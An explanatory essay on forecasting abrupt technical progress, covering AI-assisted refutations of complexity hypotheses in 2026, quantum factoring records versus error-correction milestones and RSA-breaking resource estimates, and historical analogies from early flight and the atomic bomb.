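Intermediate progress was also visible. In December 2014, after Coulom's guess, researchers including several at DeepMind reported that a neural network could predict experts' moves 55% of the time. Without looking ahead, the network beat a traditional Go program in 97% of games. Anyone who counted this as progress, rather than following only matches against professionals, would have had about ten months' warning of the first win.

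### Theoretical steps in the autumn of 2026

Unlike chess and Go programs, which have to win actual games, an algorithm in theoretical computer science can overturn a decades-old belief among researchers and still be useless on any existing computer.

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could reduce the exponent below two. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced it to 1.9992, using an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude. The paper also reduced the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

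The new 3SUM method saves a factor of *n*^0.0008. For a list of a billion numbers, this factor is 1.017, a saving of less than 2%. The method would halve the work only if the list had about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Earlier algorithms saved factors based on the logarithm of *n*, which is about 30 for a billion in base two. The new method would be faster than an algorithm that saved one such factor only on lists of more than about 2^17,600 numbers. These comparisons ignore the constant factors in the running time, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

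For theorists the step is much larger. Researchers had shown that many other problems are as hard as these two, and the same links now give slightly faster algorithms for a number of them, including comparing tree-shaped data such as the folded structure of RNA. For some problems, such as finding three points on a line, the link runs only one way. That problem has no faster algorithm yet, but the main reason for believing that none exists is gone.

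Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(ε*n*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms take

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

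steps, where the O allows for a constant factor. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but extremely slowly. The best earlier algorithms take about 1.307ⁿ steps, which is 2^(0.386*n*). Even if the constant were one, the new fraction would fall below 0.386 only above about 2^560 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's version beats the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT only above about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. Majdoddin lowered this estimate to about 2^(8.6 billion) within days of the announcement, but also shows that no algorithm in a broad class containing this one can gain anything below about 2^6000 variables. A forecaster should therefore give more credit to an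 idea from outside that class than to further reductions within it, which cannot lead to a usable algorithm.

Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that particular problems are hard. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, said that around 50 of his own could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of this work survives in a slightly weaker form if ETH is replaced with a hypothesis from 1990, which rules out running times of 2^(*n*^0.99), for example, but allows the new algorithms. That hypothesis is also unproven, and a faster algorithm could refute it.

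*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several other problems that now have theoretically faster algorithms, such as finding the largest group of points in a network with no direct links between them. It notes that the gain does not obviously extend to problems whose solution must form a single connected piece. The result does not break existing encryption. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told the news agency AFP that he expects almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

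### Was there any warning?

There were signs that the old limits for 3SUM and shortest paths might not hold. Both problems have faster solutions in the decision-tree model, which counts an algorithm's comparisons but ignores the work of deciding what to compare. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, told the interviewer Peterman that one of the earlier small speedups for 3SUM had come from this model. Researchers had also shown that a computer can check a proof of the answer to either problem faster than the textbook methods can find the answer.

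These signs were little help in predicting when the breakthrough would come. The decision-tree result for shortest paths goes back to 1976, so a forecaster who expected a breakthrough soon after it would have waited fifty years. The mathematical identity behind the new algorithm dates from 1981 and the matrix method built on it from 1982, so the main ingredients were available for more than forty years before Claude found how to combine them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

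Satisfiability problems showed neither sign. Alman and Vassilevska Williams noted this difference from 3SUM and suggested that overturning the hypotheses about satisfiability might require other techniques. Those hypotheses were refuted within weeks. Recent progress on 3-SAT had not pointed to this either, since no improvement after 2011 had lowered the figure of 1.307 by as much as 0.001. In an AFP interview carried by The Standard, Paturi described being surprised by the refutation, while Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, felt vindicated.

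The best warning may have come from outside these subfields. AI models had already produced a series of mathematical breakthroughs in 2026, so researchers' tools were improving quickly even where there was no progress on the problems themselves. A forecaster who tracked this improvement would have had good reason to raise the chance that some long-standing hypothesis would soon fall, but little basis for predicting which one.

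## Quantum computing: factoring records against error correction

Forecasters of quantum computing also have to choose whether to measure progress by factoring records or by research on error correction. The largest number that a quantum computer has properly factored has not changed since 2001. Since then, engineers have learned to correct some of their machines' errors, which they must do before they can factor large numbers.

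A qubit can hold 0, 1 or a combination of the two, and gates change the contents of one or more qubits at a time. Heat, vibration and other noise can flip a qubit's value or disturb the combination. Error correction spreads the information of one qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly checks them for errors without reading that information. Together, the physical qubits act as a single, more reliable qubit, called a logical qubit. Jaques (2025), in *Expected and Unexpected Developments in Quantum Computing*, describes this approach as a bet that one qubit with an error rate a billion times lower than today's is much harder to build than a thousand qubits with error rates ten times lower.

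### The factoring record

In 2001, IBM researchers factored 15 with a seven-qubit machine, according to *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025). In August 2025, Gidney wrote that no quantum computer had yet factored 21. Some papers report doing so, but as far as Gidney knows, they all simplified the circuit using information equivalent to knowing the answer. Hackaday, summarizing Gidney's post in February 2026, still reported no factoring of 21 without such simplifications, and nobody appears to have published one by early December.

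Ordinary computers are far ahead of quantum computers at factoring. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips in September 2026 to factor RSA-896, which has 896 bits, compared with four bits for the number 15.

Some groups claim to have factored much larger numbers with quantum devices. Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked these claims by matching the results using a 1981 VIC-20 home computer, an abacus and a dog. The dog barked three times, giving a factor of both 15 and 21. One trick behind the claims is to pick two primes that differ by only a few bits, which makes even a 2,048-bit product easy to factor. Gutmann and Neuhaus propose that researchers factor only numbers whose prime factors they do not already know.

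Gidney, who designs quantum factoring methods at Google, enjoyed the paper and recommends it. Believers and sceptics can agree that these records are worthless and still disagree about how fast the field is advancing.

### Why 21 is so much harder than 15

Most of the work in Shor's algorithm is multiplication. To factor a number *N* with *n* bits, the machine performs 2*n* multiplications and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *N*. The multipliers come from squaring repeatedly, starting from a number chosen at random. If that number is 2, the multipliers are

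for 15: 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1

for 21: 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4.

Six of the eight multiplications in the circuit for factoring 15 are by 1, so they take no work. The first multiplication always takes little work because it starts from a known value. That leaves one multiplication by 4, which the circuit can do by swapping qubits because 15 is one less than a power of two. For 21, nine full multiplications remain, and each needs 41 three-qubit gates in the best circuit Gidney knows.

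Gidney counts 21 entangling gates (gates that act jointly on two qubits) in the circuit that factors 15 and 2,405 in the circuit that factors 21, about 115 times as many. The parts listed for the smaller circuit add up to 18, not 21, but this doesn't change the conclusion. If each gate fails 1% of the time, the 21 gates have an 81% chance of running without error, and the 2,405 gates have a chance of about three in 100 billion. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chances rise to 98% and 9%. Engineers could therefore cut the error rate tenfold, which would make factoring 21 conceivable, without changing the factoring record.

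Factoring 21 with a 9% chance of success would show little about the machine. Anyone can check a proposed factor by dividing, but random guesses also succeed often with numbers this small, as they did in the QDay Prize. Gidney expects a convincing demonstration to need error correction, which could require a hundred times as many qubits. With a hundred times as many gates as well, factoring 21 could take ten thousand times the computing resources of factoring 15.

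The record also began unusually early. The 2001 machine stored its qubits in molecules in a liquid, a method that researchers already knew would be hard to scale up. If that experiment does not count, Gidney's next candidate is a 2015 experiment that used trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. The record would then have been flat for 11 years instead of 25.

### Asking for a small explosion

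In April 2026, a reader of Aaronson's blog assumed that the quantum factoring record had risen from 15 to about 21. Allowing five years for each further number, the reader expected the record to reach 100 in about 2426.

In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson replied that asking when Shor's algorithm will factor 35 is like asking the physicists of the Manhattan Project in 1943 when they would produce "at least a small nuclear explosion". Someone better informed would have asked how much uranium and plutonium they had and how much a bomb needed. For quantum computers, he recommends asking about the error rates of two-qubit gates, the error rate below which error correction works, and how many extra qubits it needs. He expects the numbers that quantum computers factor to be unimpressive until error correction works, and to grow astonishingly fast afterwards.

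The same reader objected that this argument means little if the machines never work. This is a fair complaint about the analogy, since Aaronson took it from a project that succeeded, and supporters of a project that was later abandoned could have asked for the same patience. Aaronson answered by pointing to machines with hundreds of qubits and gates that work about 99.9% of the time. He asked which specific step between these and reliable, error-corrected computing on a few thousand physical qubits would fail, and why.

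One critic in the same discussion had already named some possible obstacles: keeping qubits stable in large machines, errors that strike many qubits together, and finding errors fast enough to correct them during a computation. These are better grounds for doubt than the factoring record because experiments can test each one separately.

### The error-correction threshold

Error correction needs extra qubits and gates, which introduce errors of their own, so it helps only when the physical error rate is below a certain threshold. Below it, making the code larger removes errors faster than it adds them. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) reports that theorists had firmly established this by late 1996 for noise that is not too strongly correlated. The threshold was thus known decades before a machine could use it, unlike the thresholds that AI researchers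 discover after a model has crossed them.

In the surface code, the best-understood method, the qubits form a grid and each interacts only with its neighbours. The size of the code is its distance *d*, usually an odd number. A larger distance means that the code can survive more simultaneous errors. If *p* is the physical error rate and θ the threshold, the logical error rate is approximately

*q* = √10 · *p* · (*p*/θ)^((*d* − 1)/2),

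and one logical qubit takes about (2*d* − 1)² physical qubits.

Each time the code distance rises by two, the logical error rate falls by a factor of θ/*p*, the threshold divided by the physical error rate. With a threshold of 1% and a physical error rate of 0.1%, that factor is ten. At these rates, a distance-7 code with 169 physical qubits fails about once in 300,000 operations, and a distance-15 code with 841 fails about once in three billion. Five times as many qubits therefore allow a computation ten thousand times as long. But with a physical error rate of 0.9%, just below the threshold, the factor is only 1.1, and the distance has to rise by 44 to cut logical errors tenfold. Above the threshold, increasing the distance raises the logical error rate.

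The factoring record can stay flat for a long time and then grow rapidly. Doubling the length of the number requires about eight times as many gates, because the gate count in Shor's algorithm grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, increasing the code distance by two reduces errors by more than enough to compensate for the extra gates. Each doubling also requires about twice as many logical qubits, but going from 8 bits to 2,048 takes only eight doublings.

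Jaques projected how factoring records would grow if the number of qubits doubled every 18 months and error rates approached 0.1%. Quantum computers would factor 77 in 2032, overtake ordinary computers in 2049 and break RSA-2048 in 2052. The record would take 31 years to rise from four bits to seven, then another 20 to reach 2,048.

The shape of this projection is more reliable than its dates. Google's chips grew only from 72 to 105 qubits between 2022 and 2024, and Jaques calculated that growth at that pace would put the date at 2088.

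A simpler kind of code has already shown this sort of growth. *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* (Gidney, 2025) reports that in 2014 physicists in Santa Barbara stored an ordinary bit, a 0 or a 1, in nine qubits with a half-life of about 100 microseconds. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the half-life had reached two hours by 2024, which is 72 million times as long. Such a code protects against only one of the two kinds of error that affect a qubit, so it cannot support a quantum computation. But someone who judged the 2014 experiment by its storage time would have thought it useless.

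### A score for machines without a logical qubit

To build their index, Sevilla and Riedel solved the surface-code formula for the distance needed to reach a very low logical error rate, and worked out how many physical qubits that would take. Dividing a machine's qubits by this number gives its score in generalized logical qubits:

score = *N* / (4 · log(√10 · *p*/*q*) / log(θ/*p*) + 1)².

Here *N* is the number of physical qubits, θ is 1%, and *q* is 10⁻¹⁸, or one error in a billion billion operations. For a machine with 100 qubits and an error rate of 0.1%, the two logarithms (in base ten) are 15.5 and 1. The bracket is 63, its square is 3,969, and the score is about 0.025. The score is above zero even though the machine has only about a fortieth of the qubits it needs for one good logical qubit.

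Sevilla and Riedel assumed that breaking RSA-2048 requires 4,100 logical qubits. At an error rate of 0.1%, that means about 16 million physical qubits.

| Physical error rate | Physical qubits for one logical qubit | Score of a 100-qubit machine | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 2.1 million | 0.00005 | 8.5 billion |
| 0.5% | 47,000 | 0.002 | 190 million |
| 0.1% | 3,969 | 0.025 | 16 million |
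| 0.01% | 900 | 0.11 | 3.7 million |

Improvements in the error rate matter most just below the threshold. Cutting the rate from 0.9% to 0.5% reduces the number of qubits needed 44-fold, while a tenfold cut from 0.1% reduces it only about fourfold. The table also shows why extrapolating the score itself from the first machines below the threshold would be risky.

The exact choice of *q* makes some difference, although Sevilla and Riedel consider it unimportant. A target of one error in a trillion operations would cut the number of qubits needed to factor RSA-2048 from 16 million to 6 million.

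In their own hindcast, nine of ten past scores fell within the model's 90% intervals, by their count. That is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass because the intervals were very wide. A model fitted to data up to 2018 put the 2019 record between 0.0013 and 0.080, a 62-fold range, and the actual figure was 0.0063.

### Did fault tolerance arrive early?

Fault tolerance means computing reliably even though the parts make errors. Sevilla and Riedel gave less than a 5% chance that superconducting machines would demonstrate a proof of concept of fault tolerance, which they defined as a score of one, before 2026. (The paper's conclusion says 2024, but its abstract and results say 2026.)

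In 2024, Google used its 105-qubit Willow chip to run a surface code of distance 7. Errors fell as the code grew, the logical qubit had a lower error rate than the physical ones, and the software that identifies errors kept up with the machine. Even at a physical error rate of 0.1%, Willow would score only 0.026, so the forecast was right by a wide margin under the paper's definition.

The forecast does less well when judged by the milestone's purpose. Sevilla and Riedel wanted to know when someone would demonstrate proof-of-concept error correction, and noted in 2020 that nobody had made even one logical qubit. Google did so more than a year before their cutoff. In December 2023, a group from Harvard and QuEra, using different hardware, reported computations on 48 logical qubits made from 280 atoms. Aaronson (2023), in *Staggering toward quantum fault-tolerance*, called this more than he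 had expected that year.

The two verdicts differ because the index sets a strict standard for a logical qubit. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* reports that Willow's logical qubit failed about 772 times per million rounds of checking, whereas a score of one on the index requires a failure rate of one in a billion billion operations. That standard is sensible for a qubit in a code-breaking machine but is a poor definition of a proof of concept.

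Willow stored a logical qubit but did not compute with it, so it did not settle whether full fault tolerance had arrived. Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* says that fault tolerance has been demonstrated for at least a few logical qubits, but that existing devices are nowhere near useful for physics or chemistry. It seems that error correction came earlier than the forecast suggested, but large error-corrected computations did not.

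### IBM's 70 logical qubits

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) announced that it and the University of Chicago had run a computation on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes. The computation used 2,415 two-qubit operations, and its error rates were ten times lower than those of the physical qubits. IBM said the computation was beyond the practical reach of classical (ordinary) computers.

IBM's 70 logical qubits are hard to compare with Google's one because IBM's method detects errors without correcting them, and the researchers discard every run in which they find an error. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version of the experiment, which encoded 64 logical qubits in only 76 physical ones and kept about one run in 2,600. If the chance of a run with no detected errors falls at the same rate for longer circuits, doubling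 the circuit's length would leave about one run in seven million. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone cannot scale indefinitely.

The experiment weakens Gidney's gate count as an explanation for the factoring record. The physical circuit had 2,644 two-qubit gates, slightly more than the 2,405 needed to factor 21. The comparison overstates what IBM's machine can do, since a factoring circuit needs particular pairs of qubits to interact, and arranging this on IBM's chip would take many more gates.

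The claim to have outperformed classical computers did not last. Another group simulated the original circuit in about 159 hours on a single graphics chip. The experimenters then joined the ends of their line of qubits into a ring, which blocked that method of simulation. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) reproduced the revised experiment on eight graphics chips in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for IBM's machine, and got more accurate results (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*).

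Qiu and colleagues found that the checks had made the task easier for classical computers. The gates that are hardest to simulate could go only where they would not trigger the checks, which was mostly near the end of the circuit, where they added little difficulty. This finding is specific to these circuits and is not a general law. Still, a forecaster should be slow to record a victory over classical computers as a permanent step, because a better classical algorithm can reverse it, whereas it cannot reverse progress in suppressing errors.

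### Quantinuum's memory record

*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, October 2026) reported such progress on Helios, a 98-qubit trapped-ion machine built by the company Quantinuum. The researchers used a code similar to the surface code at three sizes and measured how often the stored qubit failed per round of checking.

| Code distance | Physical qubits, including those used for checking | Failures per million rounds |
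|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 5 |

On average, each increase in distance cut errors about twelvefold. The lowest error rate is about 150 times lower than Willow's, but it is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. The second increase in distance cut errors only about 7.6-fold, but three failures are too few to show whether the improvement was slowing.

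Lavasani and colleagues also found no sign of the long-lasting error patterns that the critics feared would undermine error correction. Errors in one round correlated noticeably only with errors in the same and neighbouring rounds. The team identified the errors after the experiment, which leaves open whether they can do so during a run. Some of their software was fast enough, but they have yet to use it that way.

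Helios had room for only one distance-7 logical qubit, which only stored information. Operations with two smaller, distance-5 logical qubits had an error rate of about 70 per million. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) repeats a report that this is roughly ten times worse than the memory result, but that compares operations at distance 5 with memory at distance 7. Memory at distance 5 had 38 failures per million rounds, so operations were only about twice as bad. The operations were also limited to Clifford gates, which classical computers can simulate efficiently, while Shor's algorithm needs other gates as well.

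Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with one error in a trillion operations. Reaching that rate from five errors per million requires about six more twelvefold reductions, which nobody has yet demonstrated. The projection is much better founded than it would have been before Helios, but it still extrapolates from three code sizes to much larger ones.

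Complete algorithms run with error correction remain small. Perlin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms*, ran two such algorithms on Quantinuum's machines. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that the largest trial used 12 logical qubits and that the researchers did not claim fault tolerance for the whole computation.

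### The falling number of qubits needed

While engineers were building better quantum computers, theorists were working out how to break encryption with smaller ones. Forecasters need to distinguish between the two main targets, RSA-2048 and elliptic-curve cryptography. The latter protects Bitcoin, among other things, and is easier for a quantum computer to break.

Gidney and a collaborator estimated in 2019 that factoring an RSA-2048 number would take 20 million physical qubits. In 2025, Gidney reduced the estimate to under one million. Preskill (2025) attributes the reduction to three ideas: a form of arithmetic that takes less space, denser storage for idle logical qubits, and a more efficient way to make the gates that are hardest to implement in error-correcting codes. None of these is a hardware improvement. The 2025 estimate assumes an error rate of 0.1%.

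In spring 2026, a group at Caltech published a design for a quantum computer that uses neutral atoms, which lasers hold in place and can move around. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) replaces the surface code with codes that link distant qubits and pack many logical qubits into one block. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* reports that the group used a language model to help find its code, which needs only about four atoms per logical qubit. Google published a more efficient attack on elliptic-curve cryptography at the same time.

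In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) gave estimates for both targets using cat qubits, which make one of the two kinds of error very rare.

| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and a collaborator, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days |
| RSA-2048 | Caltech, 2026 | 100,000 atoms | About 3 months |
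| RSA-2048 | Caltech, 2026 | 10,000 atoms | About a century |
| RSA-2048 | Londe, 2026 | 23,000 cat qubits | 3.14 days |
| Elliptic curve | Google, 2026 | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Elliptic curve | Caltech, 2026 | 26,000 atoms | A few days |
| Elliptic curve | Caltech, 2026 | 10,000 atoms | About 3 years |
| Elliptic curve | Londe, 2026 | At most 30,000 cat qubits | 1 hour |

The smallest qubit counts can be misleading because they can require much longer running times. Ten thousand atoms would be enough to factor RSA-2048 only if the attacker could wait a century. The drop from 20 million qubits to one million also came partly from accepting a longer running time. The 2019 design needs 160 million qubit-hours and the 2025 design up to 120 million, a saving of about a quarter. The trade is still valuable because the number of qubits limits today's machines.

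Londe's design needs far fewer qubit-hours, about 1.7 million, but it assumes better hardware, with each qubit flipping its value only about once a century. If each qubit flipped about once an hour, factoring RSA-2048 would take 45,000 qubits instead of 23,000. The Caltech design assumes the machine can complete a full round of error correction every millisecond. Jeff Thompson, who runs a company that builds neutral-atom computers, told Quanta Magazine that the speeds were aggressive. Mark Saffman, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wanted to see a million rounds on a smaller machine first.

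A list of the lowest estimate each year would therefore reflect both better ideas and bolder assumptions. The estimates also do not fall steadily. Early in 2026, Aaronson's *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* discussed a design of that size. In May, *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) estimated five times as many qubits for a different kind of machine.

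### What a hardware index leaves out

Sevilla and Riedel's score accounts for the number of physical qubits and their error rate, but it assumes a fixed error-correcting code and a fixed number of logical qubits for the attack. Its requirement of 16 million physical qubits was close to the best estimate when they published but badly out of date by 2025. A machine with a million qubits and an error rate of 0.1% would score 252, or 6% of the required 4,100, although Gidney estimates that it could break RSA-2048 in less than a week.

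The index also misses some hardware improvements. Ions in Helios sometimes slip out of the two states that store information, and Lavasani and colleagues used laser pulses to push them back. This cut logical errors fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. The pulses add no qubits and hardly affect the gates, so they barely raise the index.

In 2019, Google had a 53-qubit chip, and the best estimate for factoring RSA-2048 was 20 million qubits, about 380,000 times as many. With Willow's 105 qubits and the 2025 estimate, the ratio was at most about 9,500, a drop of about 40-fold. The lower estimate accounted for a factor of 20 of that drop and the larger chip for a factor of two, so an index that counted only hardware would miss the larger part of the change. These ratios leave out the fall in error rates, which brought real machines closer to what the estimates assume.

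A forecaster can correct for this by tracking both the number of qubits the attack needs and the number that machines have. If the number in machines doubles every 18 months, a 20-fold reduction in the number needed brings the date forward by about six and a half years. Jaques's projection for RSA-2048, which used the 2019 estimate, would move from 2052 to about 2046. Jaques had warned that RSA was probably easier to break than that estimate implied, but a forecaster cannot tell from such a warning how many years to subtract.

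Theorists cannot reduce the qubit requirement indefinitely. A quantum computer needs at least enough qubits to store the key, and in April 2026 Aaronson judged that the latest estimates were at most a hundred times above that minimum. At one doubling every 18 months, even the full hundredfold reduction would save only about ten more years of hardware growth.

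## Flight, the atomic bomb and the dispute over sudden progress in AI

Aaronson compared quantum computing with the Manhattan Project as it stood in 1943. That project's first bomb was enormously powerful. The first aeroplane also followed years of failure, but it flew less than a sixth of a mile. AI researchers have argued at length over which history is a better guide to very capable AI.

### The first aeroplane

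By the late 1890s several people had solved parts of the problem of flight. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, published tables of how much lift curved wings produce and made about 2,000 glider flights before he died in a crash in 1896. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unpiloted steam-powered model for more than half a mile in 1896. Petrol engines were also becoming lighter for their power.

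Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, concentrated on controlling an aircraft. In 1899 they flew a kite whose wings they could twist to make it bank, and from 1900 they tested gliders on the coast of North Carolina. The 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published data. Wilbur later recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years.

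Back in Ohio, the brothers built a small wind tunnel, tested as many as 200 wing shapes and worked out their own figures for lift. They used these data to design their 1902 glider and flew it hundreds of times. Their longest glide was more than 600 feet. Their mechanic then built a 12-horsepower engine, and on 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights. The first covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, and the last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

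A yearly count of controlled, powered flights with a pilot would have stayed at zero until 1903. Someone with access to the Wright brothers' notebooks would have seen them solve the problem of lift in 1901 and most of the problem of control in 1902, and could have expected a powered flight within a year or two. But Wilbur knew this research as well as anyone, and his 1901 forecast was wrong by 48 years. He made it just after their glider failed, before he knew that better data would fix the problem.

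An engineer could also have tracked the wrong variable, such as engine power. Langley's full-sized aircraft, funded with $50,000 from the War Department, had a 52-horsepower engine, more than four times as powerful as the Wrights'. It fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights succeeded. It had more than enough power, but its structure was unsound and the pilot had no good way to control it.

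The invention looks much more gradual when measured by usefulness. A gust of wind wrecked the Wrights' aircraft on the day of its first flight. In October 1905 their third powered machine flew 24 miles, about 150 times as far as the best flight of 1903, but it carried only the pilot. The US Army bought its first aeroplane in 1909. The first scheduled airline, which opened in Florida in 1914, carried one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay and closed within months. A shipping or railway company that ignored the news from 1903 would have lost nothing for at least ten years.

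### From "moonshine" to the bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Days later, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cite the episode as a reason for caution about any technological forecast.

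In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split other nuclei. If each split causes *k* more on average, one split leads to *k*ⁿ splits in the *n*th generation. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one. If *k* is two, about 80 generations would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium, in roughly a millionth of a second. A small piece of uranium loses too many neutrons through its surface, so *k* exceeds one only when there is more than a certain amount of uranium, called the critical mass.

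Szilard patented the idea without knowing of any element that would work. In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element with a little over half uranium's atomic weight. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the nucleus had split, a process they named fission. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had shown that fission releases extra neutrons.

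In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only around a kilogram of the rare form uranium-235. The figure was much too low (the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but it made a bomb look feasible. The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942, and in December of that year Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. The project tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later.

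A physicist following this work could have raised their estimate of the probability of an atomic bomb on several occasions before 1945, even though the power of explosives had barely changed. The discovery of fission should have raised it the most, because it supplied the reaction that Szilard had lacked. After 1940 outsiders could no longer follow the research in journals, but they could still learn from the lack of papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and took this as a sign that they were working on a bomb.

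### Power by weight and power per dollar

Gunpowder has about half the power of TNT by weight, and the best explosive before the atomic bomb had slightly less than twice the power of TNT. That is less than a fourfold improvement in more than a thousand years. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight, even counting its casing and other parts. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates that this jump equals about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

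AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that energy per dollar may be a better measure if the aim is to explode things cheaply. Nuclear weapons brought no clear jump on that measure.

| Explosive | Power by weight (TNT = 1) | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | 0.42 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | 1 | $10,500 |
| Plutonium bomb, 1946, cost of one more bomb | 4,500 | $16,800 |
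| Plutonium bomb, 1946, with a share of the whole project's cost | 4,500 | $111,000 |
| US plan for 3,000 modern weapons | – | $400 |

The cost data are weak because the figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, while those for the atomic bombs include the rest of the weapon. All of the figures also leave out delivery. A B-29 bomber could carry about nine tons, so dropping 21,000 tons of TNT, the equivalent of the Nagasaki bomb, would have taken more than 2,000 flights. A general who had to pay for aircraft and crews could therefore reasonably have seen a jump, even if someone buying explosives for a quarry would not have.

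The $400 figure is also rough, since some of the planned weapons may be refurbished old ones. But it suggests that most of the improvement in cost came after 1946, through gradual development like that of aircraft.

### Why nobody built a feeble atomic bomb

The first version of a new technology may not be much better than what it replaces, even if the technology has a large physical advantage. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, gives the example of cars with jet engines, which could in principle go much faster than cars with ordinary engines. The first ones to break the speed record broke it by only a little. The first atomic bomb could likewise have been only a little better than earlier bombs.

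Grace offers two reasons why it was not. The first is that a kilogram of uranium can release about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb was a very poor first version, releasing only about 1/4,000 of that energy per kilogram of its total weight, but this was still thousands of times more than any chemical explosive could release. The second reason is the critical mass, which prevents anyone from starting with a tiny bomb and gradually enlarging it.

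One reader objected that engineers can make quite small nuclear explosions. The Davy Crockett, a later American weapon, had a yield as low as ten tons of TNT. But its projectile weighed only about 35 kilograms, so it was still more than 200 times as powerful as TNT by weight. The reader was right that an atomic bomb need not be huge, but this does little to explain away the jump in power by weight.

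The United States spent roughly 1% of a year's national output on the atomic bomb project, spread over several years. Grace finds it odd that progress accelerated just as spending rose, if physics alone made the jump inevitable. The size of the expected jump may have attracted the money. If a cheap, slightly better bomb had been possible, governments might have built that first and spent less.

### Korzekwa's patterns

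Rick Korzekwa, who worked on AI Impacts' study of large jumps, noticed several patterns in how major technologies arrive. The clearest is that the first version is nearly always terrible. Inventors tend to sacrifice everything else to the one feature they need, as builders did when adapting a bomber to cross the Atlantic in 1919. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960 while competitors worked on designs that had clearer practical uses but were harder to get right.

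Korzekwa's main exception is the atomic bomb, which he attributes to circumstances as well as physics. The Hiroshima bomb alone used about a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, so its designers could not afford to build a useless version first and then improve it. The laser's advantage over earlier light sources was at least as large as the atomic bomb's over chemical explosives, but Maiman's first laser had little practical use. Each attempt was cheap, so he did not need to make the first one useful.

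This comparison helps forecasters consider how much a failed attempt costs, which they can't learn from physics. Training a leading AI model is expensive, which makes it more like the bomb. But companies can train small models first and learn from them, whereas nobody could learn to build an atomic bomb by exploding smaller, cheaper ones.

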